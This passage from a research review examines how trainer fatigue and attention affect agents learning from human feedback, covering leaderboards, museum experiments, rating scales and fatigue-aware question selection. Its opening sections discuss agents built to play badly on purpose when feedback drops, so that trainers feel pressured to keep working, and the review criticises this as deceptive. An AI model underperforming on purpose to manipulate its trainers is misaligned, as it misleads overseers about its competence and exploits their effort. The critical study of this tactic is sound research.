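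The paper's introduction presents the increase in feedback more confidently than this result supports. Selecting successful trainers also makes the comparison less fair. Someone who gets good results from an agent that keeps misbehaving is probably unusually persistent, and may have given frequent feedback with any agent. When the researchers removed the unsuccessful trainers, they removed deliberate noise but also people who may have failed because of the misbehaviour.

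The researchers suggest two reasons why misbehaving agents learned less. First, feedback on bad placements helps an agent tell mediocre moves from terrible ones, but the agent needs to tell the best few moves apart. Second, the students may have judged moves less accurately because the agent frustrated them. To find out which reason mattered, the researchers propose replacing the students' feedback with scores from a fixed rule and training new agents on the same moves. If those agents also did poorly, the choice of moves would explain the result.

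Deliberate mistakes could also distort feedback. Like the virtual dog's trainers in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, people may praise a misbehaving agent just for returning to ordinary play, which would teach it that ordinary play is better than it is.

The frequency formula also can't distinguish a tired trainer from a satisfied one. Someone who gives feedback only on mistakes would give none while the agent played well, and two moves without feedback would be enough to make the agent play badly. An agent might instead change its pace, which would not require deliberate mistakes. *A Need for Speed*, by Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues, proposes adapting the speed of an agent's actions so that it learns better from non-experts.

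### Is it fair to manipulate a trainer?

Knox and colleagues call deceiving trainers to get better performance "an ethically questionable trade-off". In their critique experiment, deceiving students did not produce better agents, so they had no reason to make that trade-off.

They are also cautious about agents that misbehave to get attention. They argue that an agent able to manipulate its trainer should not always do so, and that designers should ask whether the extra training is worth the person's effort. One alternative they suggest is an agent that engages the trainer only when it is unsure what to do. They also say that bad play might act as a punishment for inattention, especially if the trainer cares how well the agent does.

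A progress chart also affects trainers' effort, but it gives them accurate information for deciding whether to continue. Deliberate mistakes make the agent seem less competent than it is, so a trainer who would have stopped because the agent had learned enough may keep working on a problem that does not exist. Telling trainers how the agent reacts when they stop giving feedback would remove the deception, but the mistakes would still put pressure on anyone who wanted to rest.

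### Competing with friends on Facebook

Li, Hung and colleagues (2014) also tested competition in *Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents*, adding other people's results to the progress chart. In their study, 85 people trained agents through a Facebook app. One group used the ordinary TAMER interface and another saw their agent's past scores. A third also saw a leaderboard that ranked their agent against those of their Facebook friends and all other users of the app. A fourth saw the leaderboard too, and received Facebook notifications about their ranking when they were not using the app.

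People in the two competitive groups trained longer and gave feedback on more moves than the other groups, and their agents played better. Adding notifications to the leaderboard raised the average training time further but lowered the median, so a few people trained for much longer while the typical person trained for less time.

The researchers estimated leaderboard use by counting how often people moved the mouse over its tabs. More than half did so at least once. The count correlated strongly with the amount of training (r = 0.60 without notifications and r = 0.89 with them). People who train for longer have more opportunities to look at the rankings, so this does not show that looking at them motivated people.

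The notifications led trainers to train more, but the agents did not improve further. *Learning from Human Reward Benefits from Socio-competitive Feedback* (2014) suggests that some trainers were teaching a more complex way of playing, suited to a different scoring system. In many versions of Tetris, for example, clearing several lines at once earns extra points, but an agent that waits for such chances may clear fewer lines in total.

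*Social interaction for efficient agent learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2017), a later paper on the 85 participants, reports that notifications did improve the agents' learning. The further analysis used a score that trainers may have been trying to raise, and agents trained with notifications could do better on it. This is plausible, but a new experiment would test it better, because researchers who try a second score after a disappointing result on the first are more likely to find an improvement by chance.

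### Families in a museum

Competition had a much smaller effect on the visitors who trained the Mario-playing agent at a science museum in Amsterdam. Li and colleagues had up to four people, usually a family or a group of friends, train separate agents in the same room while facing away from one another. The 561 visitors were between 6 and 72 years old, and 352 of them were children.

Everyone saw a progress chart. Some visitors also saw a leaderboard with the first names, ranks and latest scores of the others in the room. The researchers told some visitors to show approval or disapproval with their faces as well as the keys, and said both would train the agent. Only the key presses did, because the researchers could not yet interpret faces reliably in real time. They debriefed everyone afterwards.

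| Group | People analysed | Leaderboard | Told to use facial expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 109 | No | No |
| Faces | 100 | No | Yes |
| Competition | 135 | Yes | No |
| Competition and faces | 154 | Yes | Yes |

The analysis left out 63 people, including some who interrupted their relatives or alternated rapidly between "good" and "bad". Excluding them is reasonable in a study of learning agents, but it removes some of the least attentive trainers.

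Feedback rose early and later dropped in all four groups, so neither the progress chart nor the leaderboard prevented the decline. Every group had the chart, so the experiment cannot show whether the chart delayed the decline.

The leaderboard may have increased feedback slightly. The first report on the experiment, *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* (Li, Hung and Whiteson, 2015), found that visitors with the leaderboard gave more feedback than the control group (p = 0.05), but the effect size was only r = 0.10. At that size, a randomly chosen visitor with the leaderboard has roughly a 56 percent chance of giving more feedback than a randomly chosen visitor in the control group, where 50 percent would mean no difference. In their later, fuller analysis, Li and colleagues report only a non-significant trend towards more feedback in the first 1,000 steps.

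The results for the agents' scores also depended on the analysis. The first report found no significant benefit from competition. A year later, *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2016) reported a significant improvement (p = 0.035), largest among the best trainers. This fuller analysis compared agents that usually reached the same level of the game, which can misrepresent the leaderboard's overall effect if the leaderboard affected which level an agent reached. The museum experiment therefore gives only modest support to the idea that competition produces better agents.

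Some trainers lowered their agents' scores by continuing to teach. Mario earned 100 points for finishing a level, 1 for a coin and nothing for a mushroom. Trainers quickly taught him to run to the right, which is how to finish the level. Many scores then fell, and Li and colleagues observed that trainers had moved on to more complex behaviour, such as picking up mushrooms, which required stopping Mario from constantly running right. These trainers were still engaged and may have been pleased with the result, even though the official score was lower.

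### Can a face replace a key press?

A trainer who is tired of pressing keys may still smile or frown at what the agent does. If software could interpret these expressions on camera, the agent would receive feedback without extra work from the trainer. To test this, Li and colleagues filmed the museum visitors and trained a neural network to predict from the face alone whether a visitor had pressed "good" or "bad". Each clip ran from one second before the key press to one second after it. The researchers tested the network only on visitors whose clips they had not used in training.

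The network was right 66 percent of the time in the control group, 70 percent in the faces group, 73 percent in the competition group and 78 percent in the group with both. Guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time. Visitors moved their faces more when the researchers had asked them to. They also moved them more when competing, perhaps because they cared more about the result.

These accuracies are low for training an agent. If the errors were random, a 66 percent accurate prediction would carry about a tenth as much information as a perfect label, and a 78 percent accurate one about a third. In a simulation, the researchers replaced every recorded key press with the network's prediction and trained new agents. In the three groups with lower accuracy, these agents did only slightly better than agents trained on random feedback. In the group with both competition and posed expressions,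 they reached about 10 points, compared with about 20 for agents that learned from the correct "good" or "bad" labels.

Even perfect predictions would have lost some information, because visitors could press a key several times to show a stronger opinion. Agents that learned from the original presses recovered after their scores fell midway through training, while agents that learned from simple "good" and "bad" labels did not.

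The test also relied on key presses to identify the moments when a visitor had an opinion. It therefore showed that a facial expression can sometimes replace the choice between two keys, but not that it can provide feedback when a trainer stops pressing them. A visitor who isn't pressing a key may be laughing at a relative, and a tired person's expression might look like disapproval. Li and colleagues leave open whether faces can provide feedback without key presses. *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024) adds that facial expressions alone cannot identify emotions, and that a system may take time to turn an expression into feedback.

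Asking people to use facial expressions could also distract them. It did not reduce their key presses, but Li and colleagues found that it significantly worsened training by female visitors, especially girls under 13. They do not establish why, and the finding comes from one of several comparisons by age, sex and skill.

Other signals may work better than spontaneous smiles. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), a decoder translated people's implicit signals into feedback. Agents that learned from this feedback did much better than agents with sparse rewards, and for several people they did about as well as agents with frequent, programmed rewards. The method helped even when the decoder was less accurate. But trainers must still watch the agent, so the method might only save them the effort of pressing keys.

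### What might differ when people are paid by the task

The people who tested these displays, misbehaving agents, leaderboards and cameras were internet volunteers, undergraduates, Facebook users and museum visitors, not paid crowdworkers. The only crowdworkers in these experiments trained the virtual dog, and they had no progress display or rivals.

Longer training is a good sign in a volunteer, who can stop at any time, but it lowers the hourly pay of a worker who gets a fixed sum. A worker paid $3 for a session that normally takes 20 minutes earns $9 an hour. If a progress chart made the session 2.2 times as long, that rate would fall to about $4.10. Workers would probably stop as soon as the rules allowed, so the chart might have little effect on them. If they were paid by the hour, the requester would pay for 120 percent more time to get 34 percent more cleared lines, assuming the difference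 in Tetris scores is real.

A volunteer can ignore an uncertainty bar, but a worker may suspect that the requester is using it to judge their work, which would give them a strong reason to press keys until the bar drops. A progress chart is safer because random presses should not raise the agent's score for long, although it could still seem unfair to a worker whose agent happened to learn slowly.

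Competing with strangers for money may differ from playing a game with a sibling. A leaderboard with a prize could motivate the leaders but drive away people near the bottom, leaving a more skilled group without making anyone more attentive. Workers might also choose easy items or copy answers from a chatbot to move up the rankings.

An agent that misbehaves when feedback drops would be particularly hard on a paid trainer. In a game like CerealBar, where workers earn a bonus for each point, the agent's deliberate mistakes would reduce their income, even if they had only taken a short rest or stayed silent because nothing needed correcting. Cameras would add to the monitoring of platform workers, many of whom already have software recording their activity, and someone who needs the job may not feel free to refuse.

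A test with crowdworkers would need to distinguish attention from activity. Researchers could pay every worker the same amount for an hour and randomly assign each one to see no display, a progress chart or a leaderboard. All of them would watch the same agent, scripted to improve gradually and make known mistakes. If a display keeps workers attentive, they should catch more of the mistakes late in the hour without marking more good moves as bad. If they mark more of both, the display has only made them more active.

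## Asking fewer and easier questions

People took roughly nine seconds to score a short clip of a robot in one study, and roughly 45 seconds to compare videos of a robot in another. At those speeds, a trainer can answer about 200 scoring questions or about 40 comparison questions in half an hour. An algorithm that learns more from each answer can finish before the trainer tires, so nobody has to identify careless answers afterwards.

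The simplest way to reduce trainers' workload is to give them no other task. In *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, 13 people gave a simulated robot less feedback when they also had to control it by flexing a wrist, although their control did not get significantly worse. Divided attention caused the drop in feedback, and fatigue may have played no part.

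### Good or bad, or a score out of ten

*From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of scoring a robot arm that was trying to press a green button. Ninety Mechanical Turk workers each judged 200 three-second clips. Half clicked "good" or "bad", and the other half chose a number from 0 to 10. The researchers didn't tell the workers that the second hundred clips repeated the first hundred in the same order.

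Workers spent an average of 29 minutes 22 seconds on the study with two buttons and 29 minutes 56 seconds with the finer scale. Yu and colleagues infer that scoring with the scale took little extra effort, but these times also include the consent form, the instructions and any pauses.

The table shows how often workers repeated their own judgements. The last column shows the result for someone who picks among the options at random, with equal probability.

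| Format | What counts as a match | Workers | Random clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | Same button | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10 | Same number | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10 | Within 1 point | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0 to 10 | Within 2 points | 77.7% | 40% |

Scores seem unreliable only if they have to match exactly. If scores within two points count as a match, workers were as consistent with the scale as with the buttons, even though random clicking would produce fewer matches on the scale. The scale's real advantage may be smaller, because people who favour a few numbers will match themselves more often by chance.

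The button results also show how little a single click can convey. Suppose a worker has a settled opinion of each clip but presses the wrong button with probability e. Two clicks then match with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e), so a match rate of 76.3 percent implies that e is about 0.14. Information theory measures the content of an answer in bits, and a perfectly reliable answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question carries one bit. A click with this error rate carries

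1 − H(e) ≈ 0.42 bits, where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e),

if good and bad clips are equally common. A number from 0 to 10 could carry up to log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits, but only if the worker used the whole scale evenly and without error.

People use the scale differently, so extracting the extra information takes some work. On average, a worker's scores differed significantly from those of 84 percent of the others who used the scale, compared with 58 percent for the buttons. Raw scores also did not correlate detectably better than button presses with the quantities that TAMER, COACH and similar algorithms are designed to learn. Yu and colleagues therefore built a filter that separates each person's scores into a positive and a negative group and rescales them. In the robot task, learning from the filtered scores worked better than learning from raw scores or from "good" and "bad".

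Workers' judgements shifted between the two passes, though the study did not measure fatigue. Feedback changed significantly for 27 of the 45 workers who used the scale and 15 of the 45 who used the buttons. Across both groups, 48 workers became more positive and 26 more negative by the researchers' definition. The shift could come from practice, a changed standard or tiredness, but not from contrast with the previous clip, because each repeated clip followed the same clip as before.

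### Forty-one comparisons in half an hour

Comparing two things can take much longer than scoring one. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked ten adults with partial or complete paralysis how fast a kitchen robot should move, how close it should come and how often it should announce what it is doing. Everyone watched videos of the robot and tried three ways of answering, in varying order.

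| Format | Average time | What people provided |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | A level for each setting in seven situations |
| Pairwise comparisons | Stopped at 30 min | About 41 of the 153 comparisons |
| Spoken or written comments | 6 min 16 s | 4 to 226 words, 73 on average |

Each comparison took about 44 seconds, so all 153 would have taken nearly two hours. Participants rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, which covers mental demand, effort and frustration, among other things. Comments scored better than comparisons on every scale. They also seemed less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, although they took two minutes longer.

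Effort and frustration were slightly higher for comments than for the questionnaire. Shankar and colleagues attribute this to one participant who had just finished the comparisons and was severely fatigued. Without that person, comments scored better on these scales too. Participants reported strain, but the study did not test whether their judgements got worse.

The study cannot show that comparisons are more tiring per minute than comments, because people spent 30 minutes on comparisons and only about six on comments. Six minutes of comparisons would have covered about eight pairs, and nobody tested how tiring that would be.

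The researchers also had people judge every possible pair, which is a particularly demanding form of comparison. Eighteen options, for example, make 18 × 17 / 2 = 153 pairs. If we can assume that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, finding the best of the eighteen takes only 17 comparisons, and ranking them all can take as few as 53 in a well-chosen order. Shankar and colleagues did not want to assume this. A person may prefer fast robots to slow ones and silent robots to talkative ones, yet dislike a robot that is both fast and silent because it might startle them.

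In Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), 13 people compared 40 pairs of three-second vibrations on a game controller and reported a low workload. An algorithm chose the pairs. People rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 5, and the algorithm gave less weight to uncertain answers. If one vibration was better by one unit on a person's hidden preference scale, the modeled chance of choosing it was about 54 percent at the lowest confidence and 72 percent at the middle rating. The researchers did not model fatigue, so the workload ratings are the only evidence of how tiring people found the task.

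A comment can answer several questions at once, but a person or a model has to interpret it. Shankar and colleagues used one language model to turn each person's remarks into rules for the robot, and another to check that the rules were well formed. If the first model misinterprets "that scared me", the robot may slow down when it should have kept its distance. On a labour platform, workers might also ask a chatbot to write their comments.

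*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) reports that a more detailed rating format can be faster and less tiring. Fifteen professional annotators compared chatbot answers in three groups of five. One group picked the better answer, and another used a five-point scale. The third used sliders to show how much they supported and opposed each answer, and the program counted the remainder as hesitation.

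| Format | Seconds per comparison | Reported loss of quality per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer | 45.2 | 0.08 |
| Five-point scale | 52.8 | 0.06 |
| Sliders | 38.1 | 0.03 |

These figures come from people, but they are weak evidence. Du does not define the loss of quality, and with five people per group, one fast or careless annotator could change the result. Setting sliders for two answers also took seven seconds less than making one choice, which is surprising. People may have been relieved not to have to pick a winner when they were unsure, or the slider group may have contained faster readers.

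### Asking about what the agent doesn't know

Many questions are a waste of attention because the agent could already predict the answer. *Active learning* methods look for questions whose answers the agent can't predict. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* does this for an agent that learns from both a game's points and trainers' judgements of its moves:

1. The agent plays a game and records each situation and the action it took.
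2. For each recorded action, the program estimates the probability p that it was the best one available. It combines trainers' earlier feedback with the points the agent has collected. An action the agent has rarely tried gets a less certain estimate.
3. The program converts p into an uncertainty score.
4. Trainers judge only the actions with the highest scores, and the program updates its estimates before the next round.

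The usual measure of uncertainty for a yes-or-no question is the entropy H(p), which peaks at p = 0.5. This is a poor fit for a choice among four actions. An agent that knows nothing gives each action a probability of 0.25, while an action at 0.5 is already the favourite. The paper therefore rescales p before calculating the entropy:

p′ = p / [p + (1 − p)/(N − 1)],

where N is the number of actions. The score H(p′) is highest when p = 1/N. With four actions, it works out as follows:

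| Probability that the action is best | Ordinary entropy, H(p) | Uncertainty score, H(p′) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.22 |

The researchers compared this method with asking about moves chosen at random. The first three rows of the next table give the area under the learning curve, which is larger when an agent learns faster. The last row gives the percentage of time that a simulated adult with diabetes spent in a healthy blood sugar range while the agent learned to dose insulin.

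| Task | No feedback | Random questions | Chosen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Pac-Man | 546.9 | 632.0 | 660.8 |
| Taxi | 201.3 | 209.2 | 209.8 |
| Frozen Lake, most restrictive map | 0.0 | 19.1 | 26.4 |
| Insulin dosing, adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Most of the benefit came from having any feedback at all. Choosing which questions to ask helped most when success depended on a few moves, such as passing through a particular gap on the Frozen Lake map. In the taxi game, many routes lead to the destination, so the agent may be uncertain about a move that hardly matters.

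The four trainers in these experiments were programs, not people. They gave correct feedback 90, 80, 60 and 30 percent of the time, regardless of how hard the question was or how many they had already answered. The results show that well-chosen questions can speed up learning, but not how much effort they would save a person.

### When the most informative question is the hardest

An agent is often uncertain because it is inexperienced. A new Pac-Man agent may be uncertain whether to walk into a ghost, which a person can judge at a glance. Once the agent has learned the obvious lessons, more of its remaining uncertainty is about moves or answers that people also find hard to judge. An algorithm that always asks about the most uncertain item could then give a tired trainer one hard question after another.

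Avoiding this requires separating the agent's uncertainty from the person's. A standard criterion is the *mutual information* between the answer and the person's preferences:

information = H(answer) − average H(answer, given the person's preferences).

The first term is the algorithm's uncertainty about which option the person will choose. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the algorithm knew what the person wanted, because people hesitate and make mistakes. A useful question has a high first term and a low second term.

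Suppose an algorithm has two pairs of answers and no information about which answer in each pair is better. It does have the size of each gap: the better answer leads by three points on the Bradley–Terry scale in one pair and by only half a point in the other.

| Lead of the better answer | Person picks it | First term | Second term | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 95% | 1 bit | 0.28 bits | 0.72 bits |
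| Half a point | 62% | 1 bit | 0.96 bits | 0.04 bits |

The first term is the same for both pairs, so an algorithm that selects pairs only by its own uncertainty would rank them equally. But it would take about seventeen close pairs to provide as much information as one clear pair.

The calculation is also a reason to ask the most informative questions early. If a tired trainer clicks at random on a fifth of the pairs, the information from the clear pair drops from 0.72 to 0.42 bits, while the information from the close pair drops by less than 0.02 bits. An algorithm that will show both pairs should therefore show the clear one first, while the trainer is fresh.

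Pairs can also be hard to compare when the options are too different. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people then lose a common basis for comparison. A common model of choice treats widely separated options as easy to compare, so algorithms that rely on it tend to select extreme pairs.

Their alternative assumes that a person has an ideal, such as a particular shade of blue, and judges options by their distance from it. If d₁ and d₂ are the squared distances of the two options, the person chooses the first with probability

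Φ((d₂ − d₁) / (σ₀ √(d₁² + d₂²))),

where σ₀ sets the amount of noise and Φ is an S-shaped curve such as the logistic one in the Bradley–Terry model. With that curve and σ₀ = 0.5, a person picks the closer option 81 percent of the time when the squared distances are 1 and 4. When they are 100 and 103, this falls to 51 percent, although the difference is still 3. Neither shade is anything like the right blue, so the person has little reason to prefer one.

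The algorithm therefore places the two options on either side of its best guess, at a moderate distance. If it estimates that someone wants a robot to move at 0.5 metres per second, with a likely error of about 0.1, it would compare speeds of roughly 0.4 and 0.6. Speeds of 0.49 and 0.51 would look the same, and 0.1 and 0.9 might both seem absurd. Nadagouda and colleagues tested the method on synthetic preferences, a set of text summaries and a simulated robot. Their model leaves out fatigue, because a person's reliability varies with the difficulty of the pair but not with how long they have been working.

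### Telling the trainer what to look at

An algorithm that chooses a question for a specific reason can also give the trainer that reason. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with a robot that has learned from human demonstrations. A person who shows a robot how to carry coffee may consistently keep the cup away from a laptop but pay less attention to its distance from people. The robot identifies the poorly taught aspect and discards what it inferred about it. It then asks the person to compare movements that differ mainly in that aspect and includes a short note telling them to focus on it.

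Twelve people tried this with and without the better-chosen questions, and with and without the note. They answered ten questions for each of two tasks under each condition. Both changes significantly improved what the robot learned, and each worked better with the other.

People found questions with a note easier to answer and reported a lower workload. Choosing better questions can reduce how many a trainer has to answer, but it made no detectable difference to workload (p = 0.985), so each question remains as hard as before.

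In simulations, the method outperformed standard active learning early on. The robot performed 13 percent better after five questions and 11 percent better after ten. The largest gain was 30.8 percent, after four questions in one of the twenty setups.

A narrow focus can cause problems later. When demonstrations had neglected only one aspect, simulated robots that used the note improved at first and then got worse, because the answers no longer showed how to balance that aspect against the others. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the highlighted aspect. Participants' rankings of the four conditions showed no significant preference for the note.

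The workload ratings came from twelve real participants rather than a simulation, but nobody answered more than twenty questions before giving them, so they cannot show whether the note would keep people attentive for an hour. The researchers also told the system which aspect the demonstrations had neglected. On a real job, the system could misidentify that aspect, and the note would then direct people's attention to the wrong thing.

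### A price that rises with every question

These methods choose questions as if the fiftieth tired the trainer no more than the first. *QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) is a program for choosing among designs with conflicting goals, such as low cost and durability. It has a budget of 500 units and can spend 5 on testing a design, or less on asking a person about their preferences. Later questions can use more of the budget than earlier ones.

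QUIVER can ask the person two kinds of question. A comparison asks which of two designs they prefer. An adjustment asks, for example, how much cheaper roof B would have to be to seem as good as roof A. QUIVER counts a comparison as 1 unit of effort and an adjustment as 1.15 units, because a study of 83 roofing professionals found that adjustments took about 15 percent more time and effort. At each step, QUIVER chooses the action with the highest expected benefit per unit, where the benefit of a question is the information gained.

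To represent fatigue, Burnat makes each adjustment more expensive than the last:

c(n) = c₀(1 + αn),

where c₀ is the starting cost, n is the number of adjustments the person has already made, and α is the rate of fatigue. With c₀ = 1.15 and α = 0.15, the first adjustment costs 1.15 units. After five, the next costs 1.15 × 1.75 = 2.01, and after twenty it costs 1.15 × 4 = 4.60. If an adjustment provides twice as much information as a comparison, it is the better buy at first, but comparisons become better value after the fifth adjustment.

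The table shows averages from five simulated runs. Regret is how far the recommended design falls short of the best possible one, by the simulated person's standards.

| Fatigue rate, α | Adjustments | Comparisons | Total questions | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 60 | 159 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 53 | 39 | 92 | 0.03 |
| 0.10 | 47 | 42 | 89 | 0.13 |
| 0.15 | 38 | 32 | 70 | 0.14 |

The number of questions fell from 159 to 70, but the recommendations became somewhat worse. How much worse is uncertain, because regret varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.18 at the highest fatigue rate.

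Based on the formula, QUIVER seems to have used more of its budget on questions at α = 0.15 than without fatigue, even though it asked fewer. Without fatigue, its 159 questions used about 174 units. At α = 0.15, its 70 questions used about 197, including about 165 for the 38 adjustments. This conflicts with Burnat's explanation that the number of questions fell because QUIVER moved its budget from questions to tests.

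Fatigue here is entirely an assumption. The roofing study measured how much harder one kind of question was than another, not how people changed as they answered more questions. The simulated people answered as precisely at the end as at the start, and the effort of making a comparison never increased. Burnat acknowledges that real fatigue could make answers noisier as well as more effortful, in which case late questions would be worth even less than the formula implies.

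To use such a formula with crowdworkers, a requester would have to estimate α. Asking workers to rate their workload at random points in a session would be a more direct guide than response times, but it would take up some of the attention the requester wants to save. The count n should fall after a break, or the program will treat a rested worker as exhausted.

### Passing work on when someone tires

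A requester can also send the next question to somebody else or to a program. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called FALCON that decides whether a person or an image classifier should label each picture, based on the picture itself and how many the person has already labelled in the session.

The researchers assume that accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve:

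w(ρ) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + e^(k(ρ − m))).

Here ρ is the number of pictures labelled so far, w_peak and w_base are the highest and lowest accuracy, k is the steepness of the decline, and m is its midpoint. For one set of photographs, the middle of the researchers' ranges gives a highest accuracy of 90 percent, a lowest accuracy of 45 percent, a midpoint of 75 pictures and a steepness of 0.075. With these values, the simulated person is about 68 percent accurate after 75 pictures and 46 percent after 120.

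The classifier is right 65 percent of the time on these photographs. If all pictures were equally hard, the person would be the better choice for about the first 78 pictures and the classifier after that. FALCON can do better by reserving the person for pictures that the classifier is likely to get wrong. It learns when to use the person from many simulated sessions, within a limit on how much work the person can be given. On four sets of images, it was generally more accurate than methods that assume constant human accuracy.

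The simulated workers in these tests tired much faster than most real crowdworkers seem to. Large drops in accuracy were rare among the workers Mou and colleagues studied, although those workers had an easier task, with ten categories instead of a hundred. Even so, a system built for someone who loses half their accuracy within 120 pictures would save little with workers whose accuracy barely declines.

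Replacing the person with a program is also less useful when the work is giving preferences. A classifier can learn to label photographs from existing labels, but a reward model that took over from a tired trainer would be supplying its own training data, and any mistaken preference it had already learned would go uncorrected.

When several trainers are available, the question can go to one who is less tired. The system in *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* ranks people by past accuracy, mood and fatigue. A person reaches fatigue level one after 50 labels in the current and previous parts of the working day, and gains another level for every 20 labels after that. Someone with 110 labels is at level four. If each level lowers accuracy by 2 percent, as in one set of tests, that person is 8 percent less accurate than when fresh.

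The system reduced labelling errors, but only in a simulation that lowered a person's accuracy according to their fatigue level and gave the system that level to use when choosing whom to ask. In real workers, fatigue can't be observed directly. The rule for mood is just as uncertain. It changes accuracy by 6 percent for each point on a ten-point scale, a cautious adaptation of a 12 percent gain that other researchers found in studies of happiness and productivity in different kinds of work.

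A requester could rotate workers based on how many labels they have completed, which is easy to count and doesn't require asking about their mood. But each replacement has to learn the task, and workers paid per item lose income when they are rotated out. The count also doesn't include work on other platforms, although a few gold questions at the start of a session might show whether someone is already making mistakes.
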